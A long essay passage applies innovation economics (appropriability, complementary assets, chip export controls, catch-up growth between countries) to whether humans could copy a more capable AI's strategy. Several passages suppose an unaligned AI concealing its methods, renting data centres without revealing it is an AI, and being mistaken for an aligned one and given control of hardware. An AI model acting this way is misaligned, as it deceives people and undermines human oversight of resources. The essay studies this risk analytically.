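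The Indian experiment doesn't isolate the effect of skill either. Plants that received months of help adopted far more practices than plants that received only the analysis, but the consultants were also persuading the owners and holding their attention while they taught. The best evidence that a lack of skill prevents copying comes from harder technologies, such as the steel plants in China that received Soviet machines without Soviet instructors.

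### A follower with AI assistants

Both experiments took place before firms could get help from capable AI systems, so they give some evidence of where such help would matter, but not how much. An AI assistant would be most useful for practices that the Indian owners had never heard of. It would have more trouble with the owners' mistaken beliefs, because an owner who thinks his quality is excellent has no reason to ask how to improve it. An assistant that monitored the factory's records could point out quality problems unprompted, but the owner would still have to believe it. The consultants had to run trials on real looms to persuade people, and an AI might have to do the same.

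AI could have its largest effect on skill. In the model, an assistant that explains other people's research makes learning less difficult. If *d* falls from 80 to 20 in the earlier example, the share of rivals' research that the firm can use rises from 20% to 50%, even though the firm does no more research. If *d* falls to zero, the firm can learn from others without doing research of its own.

Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could simply buy absorptive capacity by hiring consultants or new staff. Much of the necessary knowledge is about the firm itself, including its routines and needs, and people learn it only by working there. An AI with access to all of a firm's documents could learn much of this faster than a new employee. But it would miss anything nobody had recorded, such as which written rules the workers ignore.

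It also matters whether the assistant advises or acts. An AI that only answers questions is like the consultants' one-month analysis, after which plants adopted few of the practices. An AI agent that reviews defects every morning and orders the repairs is more like the four months of help, and it wouldn't leave for another job as the Indian managers did. But a follower that stops training its own people because it has such an agent could be unable to copy the leader if it lost access.

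Leaders can use AI assistants too. If AI mainly makes existing knowledge easier to absorb, followers should benefit more, because they have more to learn from others. If it mainly makes new research more productive, it could help leaders at least as much, and the gap might not narrow.

When the leader is a more capable AI, the human followers rely on their assistant to understand the leader's strategy. If humans are to make the decisions, the assistant also has to explain the strategy to people who may lack the background to follow it. Letting the assistant decide, as in Wei Dai's chess example, avoids the need to explain, but an assistant much weaker than the leader will still have trouble understanding the strategy.

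AI assistance would not by itself remove conflicts of interest. In Sialkot, an AI could have worked out how many pentagons fit on a sheet, so the owners wouldn't have had to rely on the cutters' opinion. The cutters would still have lost money by using the new die, and the owners would still have had to change the cutters' pay.

People who depend on an AI to judge another AI's strategy are in much the same position as those owners, because they have to rely on a party that knows more than they do and may have different goals. Atkin and colleagues could overcome this problem cheaply because an owner could watch a cutter use the die and count the panels. Humans could test an assistant in the same way on strategies with quick and visible results, but not on a plan whose results take ten years to appear.

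## How leaders keep the returns: secrecy, lead time and complementary assets

A follower can copy a leader successfully and still gain little. For example, humans who see an AI buy shares can buy the same ones an hour later, but they earn less because the AI's purchase has already pushed up the price.

Appropriability is the degree to which an innovator can keep the returns from its innovation instead of losing them to imitators. A follower may be able to copy an innovation but gain less from it than the leader did. Christiano's assumption requires both that humans can copy the AI's strategy and that their version wins about as much influence as the AI's. Imitation costs, tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity all affect whether a follower can copy, while the gain from copying depends mostly on who got there first and what else each side owns.

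### How managers protected their innovations

The research managers in the Yale survey also rated how effectively different methods protect the returns from an innovation, on a scale from one (not at all effective) to seven (very effective). Levin and colleagues asked separately about new products and new manufacturing processes. The methods included lead time, which is the innovator's head start, and moving down the learning curve, which means cutting costs by gaining experience in production.

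Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, asked American manufacturers similar questions in 1994. They wrote to the managers of 3,240 research laboratories, received 1,478 replies and excluded the smallest firms, leaving a sample of 1,165. They asked what share of the laboratory's innovations each method had effectively protected over the previous three years, rather than asking for a score.

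| Protection | Yale survey, products (1–7) | Yale survey, processes (1–7) | 1994 survey, products | 1994 survey, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.41 | 5.11 | 53% | 38% |
| Learning curve | 5.09 | 5.02 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sales and service | 5.59 | 4.55 | 43% | 31% |
| Manufacturing facilities and know-how | Not asked | Not asked | 46% | 43% |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 | 51% | 51% |
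| Patents | 4.33 | 3.52 | 35% | 23% |

Patents did poorly in both surveys, mainly because rivals can legally invent around them. The drug industry was the only one in which most managers in the Yale survey rated product patents above every other protection. Secrecy worked better for processes than for products in that survey, presumably because a firm has to show its product to customers but can keep visitors out of its factory. Similarly, few people may see an AI's methods even though everyone sees its outputs.

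Lead time seems to protect innovators even where copying is quick and cheap. Levin and colleagues found almost no relationship between how highly managers rated lead time and how long it took or how much it cost to duplicate an innovation. The few statistically significant correlations were all below 0.15. Noise in the survey answers could hide a real relationship, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because the same managers' ratings of patents did correlate with longer duplication times. A firm that has the market to itself for even six months can sign up the best customers and start lowering its costs.

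Cohen and colleagues found that firms usually combined several protections, sometimes for the same innovation. A firm might keep a product secret until its launch, then rely on patents and a large sales force. Industries that relied on lead time also tended to rely on their sales, service and manufacturing capabilities, which suggests that a head start is worth most to a firm that can immediately produce and sell in quantity. But the study's percentages weight every innovation equally. Patents that protect only one innovation in ten could still protect most of a firm's profits if that innovation is a bestseller.

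The largest change between the two surveys was in secrecy. For a fair comparison, Cohen and colleagues used only large firms in 33 industries that both surveys covered. For products, secrecy was not among the top two protections in any of these industries in the Yale survey, but in 1994 it was in the top two in 24 of them. For processes, the number rose from 12 to 31. Cohen and colleagues could not explain the rise. The wording of the questions differed between the surveys, but Japanese managers who answered the newer questions rated secrecy the least effective of the main protections, so the new wording doesn't automatically favour secrecy.

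Secrecy also ranks ahead of patents in more recent surveys. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics table *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies* reports that in 2022, 45.5% of companies that did or funded research called trade secrets very important, and 28.1% said the same of utility patents, the ordinary kind that covers inventions. Among software publishers, the figures were 45% and 16%. *Innovation and appropriability*, by Mezzanotti and Simcoe, reports the same order in US Census data from 2008 to 2015. Neither survey covered lead time, so they can't show whether it still matters as much as secrecy.

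Secrecy would protect an AI by stopping followers from copying what it does, while lead time would make the copy worth less. Monitoring the AI would help humans only against secrecy, because even if they learned of everything it did at the moment it acted, they would still be second to every opportunity. They could avoid this if they had an equally capable aligned AI that found the same opportunities at the same time, as Christiano imagined.

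### When the imitator wins

Being first often isn't enough to keep the returns from an invention. In the late 1960s Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, began the work that led to the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI was not set up to provide. General Electric and a smaller firm, Technicare, already sold medical equipment and had good reputations for service. They also had engineers capable of examining EMI's scanner and copying its essential features.

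General Electric began taking orders for CT scanners in 1976. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead to Technicare, which General Electric soon overtook. In 1979 Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of its scanner business forced EMI to accept a takeover.

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 article, Teece uses this case to explain who profits from an innovation. He argues that this depends largely on two things. The first is how well the innovator can protect the idea, either by law or because the technology is hard to copy. The formula for Coca-Cola syrup is well protected, while the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources, has almost no protection because anyone who reads about it can use it.

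The second is who owns the complementary assets, the other things needed to profit from the idea, such as factories or distribution. Some are generic. A factory that makes running shoes can make a new design with much the same equipment, apart from the moulds for the soles. Others are specialised. When Mazda introduced rotary-engine cars, it needed repair shops equipped for that engine, and those shops depended on Mazda's success.

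| Protection of the idea | Assets needed | Who tends to profit |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Generic | The innovator, which can license the idea or hire others to make the product |
| Strong | Specialised | The innovator, which has time to build or buy the assets, unless someone has locked them up |
| Weak | Generic | Whoever produces most cheaply, often an imitator |
| Weak | Specialised | Whoever owns the assets, who may be the innovator, an imitator or a supplier |

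EMI was in the last row and did not own the complementary assets. Dow Chemical was closer to the third row. It began making rigid polyurethane foam in the 1960s, and many small firms with lower costs quickly copied it.

Early in an industry's history, specialised assets are of little use because nobody knows which design will become standard, and the assets may suit the wrong one. A follower can benefit from waiting. The British company De Havilland put its Comet jet airliner into service before Boeing's 707 but had committed itself to a flawed design, and it never recovered. Once a design becomes standard, firms compete on price, and the owners of factories and distribution networks gain the advantage.

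A follower that wins this way may not keep its gains either. The IBM PC of 1981 contained no especially advanced technology, but IBM had shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984. Other manufacturers then built compatible machines with the same Microsoft software and Intel processors, which IBM did not control, and took most of the market.

Teece chose these cases to illustrate his argument, so they show that an imitator can win but not how often this happens. The surveys give his argument some independent support. Managers in the Yale survey rated sales and service, which are complementary assets, as the best protection for new products.

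### Computing hardware

The main complementary asset in AI is computing hardware. A follower that has a leader's methods, or even a copy of its model, still needs chips to use them. Most AI chips are generic in Teece's sense, because the same chip can train or run many different models. A follower could buy or rent them in an open market, so owning them would not protect a leader for long.

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, so Chinese developers can't buy them freely. Teece remarked that a firm can rarely gain exclusive control of a complementary asset without a government's help, and the export restrictions are an example of such help.

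The Chinese company Huawei offers an alternative. In *Huawei Horinger*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia had about as much computing power in November 2026 as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and cost about $6.4 billion. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, also by Epoch AI, puts this at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The figure compares two sites rather than the two countries' total capacity, and Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips elsewhere.

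Huawei can't easily catch up by making more chips, because it makes far fewer than Nvidia and each is less powerful. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, which is the fast memory that AI chips need. It expects this gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two figures gives Nvidia's advantage in total computing power, which would fall only from roughly 200 times in 2026 to 100 times in 2028.

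Buying chips would be much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, estimates that US exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more AI computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The leader's protection therefore depends on export controls that the US government could lift quickly.

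A follower can also get more out of worse hardware. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips. Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) gives DeepSeek's own measurements from live use. The average request contained 98,400 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Users typically waited about 0.28 seconds for the first token of the reply, and the system then produced about 138 tokens a second.

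These speeds depend heavily on DeepSeek's reuse of stored results from earlier calculations. Stored results covered 97.2% of the input, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 tokens of an average request from scratch. Users with less repetitive requests would get slower replies from the same chips.

Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at China's CCID research institute, told Science and Technology Daily that Chinese chips can compete for the work of running trained models before they individually match the best foreign chips. A trained model's parameters stay fixed, so engineers can tailor the software to one type of chip. Moving this work to Huawei's chips could free better chips for developing the next model. But Zhong said DeepSeek had not released everything needed for a full online service, including its distributed storage and the software that shares work between machines. Anyone who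 copies the published code still has to build those parts.

Training a new model is harder to move to other chips than running an existing one. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. A follower with weaker hardware may therefore be able to use what it has copied long before it can produce the next model.

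### Methods that work better at large scale

Hardware can also determine how much a follower gains from a method that anyone can copy. Suppose a published technique lets every chip do 20% more work. A leader with a million chips gains the equivalent of 200,000 more, and a follower with 70,000 chips gains the equivalent of 14,000. The follower still has 7% of the leader's computing power. Copying preserves each side's share when a method's benefit is proportional to the assets it is used with, which is all that Christiano's assumption requires. When a method works better at larger scale, the follower's share shrinks even if its copy is perfect.

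Some of the most important methods in AI seem to be of the second kind. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train an AI to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by testing important innovations on small models. Those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold improvement. From other studies, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten.

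Gundlach and colleagues then repeated some comparisons at several scales. Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, had a larger advantage over the older LSTM networks when training used more computing power. After allowing for this, the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. Many other innovations helped about equally at every scale tested.

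A simple formula shows what this means for a follower. If a method's efficiency gain grows in proportion to computing power raised to the power *a*, a follower with a fraction *s* of the leader's computing power gets this fraction of the leader's gain:

fraction of the gain = *s*^*a*

If *a* is zero, scale doesn't matter and the follower gets the full gain. If *a* is 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, a follower with 7% of the leader's computing power gets 59% of the gain. A method that makes the leader's training ten times as efficient then makes the follower's 5.9 times as efficient. The follower's effective computing power, which counts these improvements, drops from 7% of the leader's to about 4%.

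The follower can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. But with 7% of the leader's chips, it would need more than three and a half years to match a three-month training run, and the leader would have moved on by then.

This result has two limitations. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from experiments far smaller than the training of a leading model. Also, anyone who can afford a moderately large training run can get the transformer's advantage, and many followers now can. Followers lose out mainly on methods whose benefits appear only near the frontier, and it is unclear how many future methods will be like that.

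### When the follower owns most of the assets

Chinese developers have fewer chips than the leader they are following, but in Christiano's case the followers are humans, who start with most of the world's resources and so have the advantage in complementary assets. An AI that finds a better way to design drugs or run factories needs laboratories and power stations, nearly all of which humans own, and customers, nearly all of whom are human. If humans can copy the method, they could profit from it more than the AI does, as General Electric did with the CT scanner that EMI invented.

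Methods that work better at scale would help the humans further, but only if they pool their hardware. A coalition with 99% of the world's computing power has 99 times as much as an AI with 1%. With *a* = 0.2 again, a method the AI invented would improve the coalition's efficiency 2.5 times as much as the AI's own. The 99 separate groups in Taylor's proof would get no extra benefit.

But General Electric had engineers who could build a scanner. Owning the assets doesn't help people who can't work out how the AI uses its own. Holding 99% of the world's wealth also doesn't mean holding 99% of every asset. Houses and farmland are little use for copying a strategy that requires chips, and an AI with 1% of all wealth might hold a much larger share of the best hardware.

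How long the humans' advantage lasts depends first on whether the AI can rent what it doesn't own. The owner of a data centre profits from a customer who pays well, even if humans as a whole lose by it, and the customer may not reveal that it is an AI. Teece thought that asset owners could take all the profits from a poorly protected innovation only if they had an airtight monopoly. There are thousands of competing data centres, factories and laboratories, so their owners have no such monopoly. Unless the owners or governments agree on whom to refuse, the advantage might end as soon as the AI signs a contract to rent what it needs.

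If humans did refuse, the AI would have to build its own assets, as Huawei is trying to do. Huawei has ample money, skilled engineers and strong government support, but by Epoch AI's estimates it would still be about 100 times behind Nvidia in 2028. This suggests that control of chipmaking could protect humans for years. An AI would also find it hard to build in secret, since Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images. A more capable AI might build faster than Huawei, but no one knows how much faster. It might also learn to do more with the chips it had, as DeepSeek has done on a smaller scale.

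Owning complementary assets helps humans only if they also control them. Teece warned innovators that a business partner may learn their technology and become a competitor, and humans who let AI agents run their data centres and factories take a similar risk. If people mistake an unaligned AI for an aligned one and put it in charge of their hardware, it can use their assets without having to buy or build its own.

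Even a majority that keeps control has to keep investing, because chips become obsolete within several years. Owning 99% of today's hardware will give little advantage in ten years if most of the new hardware goes to the AI.

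## Catch-up growth between countries

Countries provide the longest record of followers trying to catch up with a leader, and for most of the past two centuries the followers fell further behind. According to figures used in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017), average income per person in the West rose from 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 to 7.2 times by 2000. The gap widened even though the technologies that made the West rich spread to most of the world.

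### Why a poorer country might grow faster

Gerschenkron based his idea of the advantage of backwardness on how European countries industrialised. He argued that the further behind a latecomer was, the more technology it could borrow, and the faster it could grow once it started.

Gerschenkron also thought latecomers needed different institutions from the leader's. British manufacturers had expanded gradually, largely out of their own profits. Germany, which started later and needed large factories quickly, relied on big banks to finance them. Russia was even further behind and relied on the state.

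A second reason for catch-up is investment, which requires no copying. In the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956, a country with few machines gains more from an extra one than a country that already has many. Poor countries can therefore grow quickly by investing, even if they learn nothing new.

In 1986 the economist Moses Abramovitz added a condition to Gerschenkron's argument. A backward country can exploit foreign technology only if it has "social capability", which includes an educated workforce, as well as firms, banks and a government that can organise and finance large-scale production. Social capability resembles a firm's absorptive capacity but also covers politics, such as whether established interests can block change. Abramovitz admitted that nobody knew exactly what it was or how to measure it. This makes the idea hard to test, because one can always say afterwards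 that a country that failed to catch up lacked social capability.

### Two tests and a half-life

Economists call the narrowing of income gaps between countries convergence. Convergence is unconditional if poorer countries grow faster on average, whatever their other differences. It is conditional if they grow faster only when compared with richer countries that have similar schooling, investment and institutions. Convergence can be conditional without being unconditional if poor countries tend to have worse schools and governments, and these slow their growth more than being behind speeds it up.

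The tests compare many countries over the same period:

unconditional: *g* = α − *b* · ln(*y*)

conditional: *g* = α − *b* · ln(*y*) + *c* · *Z*

Here *g* is a country's average annual growth in income per person, *y* is its income per person at the start, and *Z* stands for schooling, institutions and other influences on growth. A positive *b* means convergence. Over a period of *s* years, *b* equals (1 − e^(−β*s*))/*s*, where β is the speed of convergence, the share of the remaining gap that a country closes each year. The time it takes to close half of the gap is

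half-life = ln 2 / β

If the gap closes at 2% a year, half of it closes in 0.693/0.02, or about 35 years. The gap is measured in logarithms, so a country that starts with a quarter of the leader's income has closed half the gap when it reaches half the leader's income. After another 35 years it would have 71%. To get from a quarter to a half in 35 years, it must grow two percentage points a year faster than the leader on average, or about 4% a year if the leader grows at 2%.

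In conditional convergence, each country approaches the income that its own schools and institutions can support. The usual estimate is that it closes two per cent of the remaining gap each year. For a badly governed country, that income may be far below the leader's, so the country can close half the gap in 35 years and still be poor.

### Divergence, then slow convergence

Economists who ran these tests in the 1990s found conditional convergence but no evidence of unconditional convergence since 1960. Income gaps had widened over longer periods. Lant Pritchett calculated that the ratio of income per person between the richest and poorest countries grew fivefold from 1870 to 1990.

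Income per person in the United States was 17 times India's in 1950 and nearly 30 times in 1990, but by 2017 the ratio had fallen to nine. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) shows that India was part of a wider trend. In three standard datasets, poorer countries had grown faster on average than richer ones since the mid-1990s. This was mostly because growth in poorer countries had sped up, although growth in rich countries also fell by about half a percentage point. The share of low-income countries with shrinking incomes fell from 42% in the 1980s to 16% in the 2010s.

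Convergence was slow, however. Patel and his co-authors estimated a speed of 0.425% a year for 124 countries between 2000 and 2019, which implies a half-life of about 170 years under their slightly different formula. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.1% to 0.7% a year, which corresponds to half-lives between about 95 and nearly 600 years.

Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, found a similar turn. Incomes diverged at 0.5% a year from 1985 to 1995 and converged at 0.7% a year from 2005 to 2015. They also investigated why. Conditional convergence had held throughout, so the change had to come from the other influences on growth. The two tests are connected by

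unconditional speed = conditional speed − (how much better *Z* is in richer countries) × (how much *Z* adds to growth)

If the conditional speed had been 2% throughout, the advantages of richer countries would have been worth 2.5% in the first period, when divergence was 0.5%, and only 1.3% in the second, when convergence was 0.7%. Kremer and colleagues found that richer countries still had better institutions and policies, by about as much as their incomes would predict, but that institutions and policies no longer predicted growth as well. In 1985, a political rights score one standard deviation higher predicted 0.6% more annual growth over the next decade. By 2005, it predicted almost no extra growth.

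This complicates Abramovitz's argument. Perhaps only terrible institutions prevent catch-up, and fewer countries now have them. Or perhaps economists in the 1990s tried so many explanations on so few countries that some of the patterns they found arose by chance. Kremer and his co-authors accept that either could be true, and that two decades of convergence might be a blip after centuries of divergence.

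Others question whether convergence happened. In *Comment*, a reply to Kremer and his co-authors, Acemoglu and Molina report that the convergence findings depend on leaving out country fixed effects. With fixed effects, the test compares each country with its own past and allows each its own long-run income level. Kremer and his co-authors answer that fixed effects remove the differences between countries that a study of convergence is about. The test without fixed effects is more relevant to a follower that wants to match a leader, since reaching its own, permanently lower level would not be enough.

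A gap can also narrow because the leaders slow down. In *Convergence from Above*, Imam (2026) estimated how much income each country's investment, population and education could support. Countries with incomes above that level tended to grow more slowly afterwards. He attributes about a third of the convergence between 1960 and 2019 to this slowdown near the top and the rest to poorer countries rising.

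### Since 2019

The newest figures are worse for follower countries. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) projects nearly a decade of lost convergence for developing economies other than China and India. Almost half of developing economies have not narrowed the gap with rich countries since 2019, Fortune (2026) reported from the same release. The poorest countries did worst, and the World Bank's *The post-pandemic recovery* reports that the gap in income per person between low-income countries and advanced economies widened by about 10% between 2019 and 2025.

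Convergence may have stopped even before the pandemic. In a blog post for the University of Manchester's Global Development Institute, Paul and Sumner measure inequality between countries with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all countries have the same average income and rises towards one as the gaps grow. The coefficient fell from about 0.60 in 1990 to 0.52 in 2015 and has barely moved since. When they weight countries by population and leave out China and India, it rose from about 0.55 in 1990 to more than 0.62 in 2024.

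The spread of particular technologies is a better measure of copying than income figures, which measure it only indirectly. The pandemic and the energy crisis reduced incomes for reasons that have little to do with how easily countries can copy technology, and part of the earlier convergence came from investment and commodity prices.

### How long technologies take to arrive

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, although newer technologies spread faster.

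Comin and Mestieri extended this work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and distinguished two ways a follower can fall behind. The adoption lag is how long a technology takes to arrive, and the intensity of use is how much of it a country then uses, allowing for the size of its economy. They inferred both from graphs of each technology's spread. Late arrival shifts the whole curve to the right, and low use shifts it down.

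The average lag was 42 years. The table gives their estimates for eight technologies, with intensity converted from logarithms into a share of the Western level.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Average intensity of use, compared with Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
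| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Adoption lags shrank everywhere, and fastest in poor countries. But the gap in intensity of use widened, though unevenly across technologies. When Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a growth model, the income gap between Western and other countries grew 2.9-fold from 1820 to 2000, about three quarters of the actual 3.9-fold increase. In their model, late adoption explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use explains the divergence in the twentieth.

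A simplified version of the model shows how a follower can get technologies sooner and still make no progress. If the leader grows at a rate *g*, and the follower adopts everything *D* years late, then

follower's income as a share of the leader's = *I* × e^(−*gD*)

*I* is the share of the leader's income the follower would have if it adopted every new technology immediately but used technologies no more intensively than it does now. With a leader growing at 2%, a lag of 50 years and an *I* of 0.8, the follower has 29% of the leader's income. If the lag falls to 15 years while *I* falls to 0.4, it has 30%, because the less intensive use offsets almost all the gain from getting technologies 35 years sooner.

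Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why intensity diverged. Later technologies may depend more on other things poor countries lack. A car needs roads, fuel and mechanics, and a computer is of limited use to a firm that hasn't reorganised its work around it. The Chinese steel plants that received Soviet furnaces without instructors had the same problem on a smaller scale.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, updated the estimates using 31 technologies. The average lag was 41 years, and developing economies used technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. The gap seemed to have vanished for mobile networks. Fourth-generation (4G) networks reached countries after an average of two years, and developing economies used them 135% as intensively as advanced ones.

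But the data on mobile networks count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. In the same study, developing economies used mobile phones and the internet less than half as intensively as advanced economies did. The 4G figures therefore show how fast a technology can arrive, but give little indication of whether people have caught up in using it.

Manufacturing is the most encouraging exception. In *Unconditional Convergence*, Rodrik (2011) found that since 1990, less productive manufacturing industries had closed the gap in output per worker by 3.0 to 5.6% a year, without adjusting for differences between countries. At that rate, the gap halves in 12 to 23 years. Factories in different countries often use similar machines and compete for the same customers, so a manager can easily see how far behind a plant is. Whole economies catch up more slowly, partly because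 most workers in poor countries are on farms or in small shops, which don't use similar machines to their foreign counterparts or compete with them for customers.

### Countries that caught up and countries that stalled

After the Second World War, Japan caught up faster than any large country had before, and South Korea and then China followed. All three bought much of their technology. In the 1950s the company that became Sony licensed the transistor from the American firm Western Electric and was soon selling transistor radios. In South Korea, Hyundai launched its Pony car in 1975 with a Mitsubishi engine, an Italian body design and help from a team of British engineers. Hyundai took another 16 years to produce an engine of its own design.

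Lee's *Keun Lee points out that emerging markets were once closing in on the G7* (2026) compares income per person with the American level, adjusting for price differences.

| Country | Earlier share of US income per person | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 29.2% in 2021 | 33.5% in 2026 |
| India | 10.4% in 2016 | 13.6% in 2026 |
| Brazil | 30.8% in 2011 | 25.9% in 2019, and little change since |
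| Japan | 86% around 1990 | 63% in 2026 |
| Germany | 97% in 2011 | 81% in 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 81.3% in 2016 | 71.6% in 2026 |

China and India are two of the most successful followers of recent decades. China closed about 2.4% of its remaining gap with America each year, and India about 1.3%. At that pace, China would reach 58% of the American level around 2055. By another measure, total output at current prices, China fell from 76.6% of the American level in 2021 to 63.8% in 2025.

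Lee describes Brazil and South Africa as stuck in a "middle-income trap", with wages too high to compete with poor countries and technology too weak to compete with rich ones. Patel and colleagues found no such trap on average, because middle-income countries have grown faster than any other group since the mid-1980s. Both can be right, because some countries do stall at middle income, though reaching it doesn't seem to make stalling more likely.

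Economists still disagree about why South Korea succeeded where Brazil stalled. One common explanation is that both governments protected their manufacturers from imports, but South Korea tied cheap credit to exports. To sell abroad, a firm had to match foreign quality, so the firm and the government soon found out whether its copying had worked. A firm that sold only in a protected home market could be wrong about this for years, as the Indian mill owners were about the quality of their cloth.

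### Good at catching up, worse at the frontier

Most of the countries in Lee's table that were once close to the American level have since fallen back. Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that the institutions that help a country catch up can hold it back once it has caught up. A follower knows roughly what it is aiming for, so planners, banks and large firms can coordinate investment in proven technology. At the frontier nobody knows which idea will work, so it is best to let many independent firms try different things and allow most of them to fail.

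Frey's clearest example is Japan. By 1980 its car workers were 17% more productive than American ones. Mansfield found that about two thirds of Japanese research spending went on improving processes, and close ties between firms, banks and suppliers suited steady improvement. When the most valuable innovations shifted to software, those strengths counted for less. Frey makes a similar argument about planned investment and state-owned firms in postwar France and Italy. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit, but its centrally controlled electronics industry at Zelenograd never matched Silicon Valley.

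The first half of this argument resembles Gerschenkron's view that being late forced countries to rely on banks and the state. The second half rests on a few cases that could have other explanations. Japan's population aged quickly, which lowers income per person by reducing the share of people who work, and its banks were in crisis for much of the 1990s. Germany also had close ties between banks and industry, yet its income per person was 97% of America's as late as 2011.

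If Frey is right, people who organised their economy and research around copying a more capable AI could learn to copy efficiently and still struggle to take the lead. They would also be in trouble if the AI stopped producing anything they could copy, as East German firms were when their spies stopped reporting.

### Followers inside rich countries

Productivity gaps can widen even between firms that share a language, laws and a labour market. In *The best versus the rest*, Criscuolo, Andrews and Gal (2019) compared the world's most productive firms with all the others and found that the leaders pulled away in labour productivity throughout the 2000s. The gap remained after they allowed for differences in capital and in firms' markups over cost. It grew most in information and communication services, where a firm with slightly better software can serve a whole market. They also found that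 firms behind the leaders were catching up more slowly than before.

An earlier OECD version of *The Best versus the Rest* suggests two causes. Lagging firms may find it more expensive to compete as production depends more on ideas, or barriers to entry may protect firms from having to improve. The second explanation has some support, because productivity gaps widened much more in sectors where governments had done least to increase competition.

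In *Last but Not Least*, Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues (2024) found that the least productive firms in 13 countries tended to catch up between 1995 and 2014, but more slowly in industries that relied heavily on digital technology and skilled workers. This slowdown was greater in countries where many people had jobs that didn't match their skills. *Rewiring Europe* (2026) argues that the slow spread of innovations between firms, sectors and regions now limits European productivity more than a lack of new ideas does.

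These results matter for AI because digital and skill-intensive industries are the most like it. Any firm can buy the same computers and much of the same software, so the results don't mean that digital technology is always hard to copy. But firms, like countries, can own the same technology and still get less out of it than others do.

### Leaders who were willing to sell

Most of the countries that caught up had help from the leaders, who profited by selling machines, licensing patents and building factories abroad. Mitsubishi could earn money from Hyundai's cars for years before Hyundai became a serious rival. Trade also made both sides richer, so a leader could do well even while its lead shrank. Where leaders tried to keep their technology from followers, as with stealth aircraft and the technology that East Germany stole, catching up was slower and less complete. An AI competing with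 humans for long-run influence might sell them its products, but it would have little reason to teach them methods that would reduce its share of that influence.

The successful followers were also catching up with leaders whose income per person grew by only about 2% a year. At that rate, a country with half the leader's income is about 35 years behind, and much of what it learns over a decade is still useful at the end. Hyundai therefore had time to spend 16 years learning to design an engine.

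A country can also benefit from growth that closes the gap with the leader slowly or not at all. If its income doubles in 35 years while the leader's also doubles, its people live much better, even though their income is still the same fraction of the leader's. In a contest for influence, though, the outcome depends on each side's share of resources. Humans who doubled their resources while an AI quadrupled its own would be richer but have a smaller share.

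## Whether the gap closes when the leader keeps speeding up

A more capable AI might expand its resources much faster than the leading countries, which grew 2% a year. The value of a late copy depends on how much the leader grows during the delay.

### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does, equally well, but always *L* years later. If the leader grows by a fraction *g* each year, then

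leader's advantage = (1 + *g*)^*L*

| How fast the leader grows | Its advantage over a follower three months behind | Its advantage over a follower one year behind | Delay that doubles the leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.005 times | 1.02 times | 35 years |
| Doubles every year | 1.19 times | 2 times | 1 year |
| Doubles every 3.5 months | 1.8 times | 11 times | 3.5 months |
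| Doubles every month | 8 times | 4,096 times | 1 month |

The third row uses a measured rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model can complete about half the time. METR first found that this doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an article from early 2026, reports a doubling about every 3.5 months for more recent models. A follower that stayed exactly one year behind would have seen the leader's time horizon grow from 3.3 times its own to more than ten times, though that doesn't mean the leader would have ten times as much influence.

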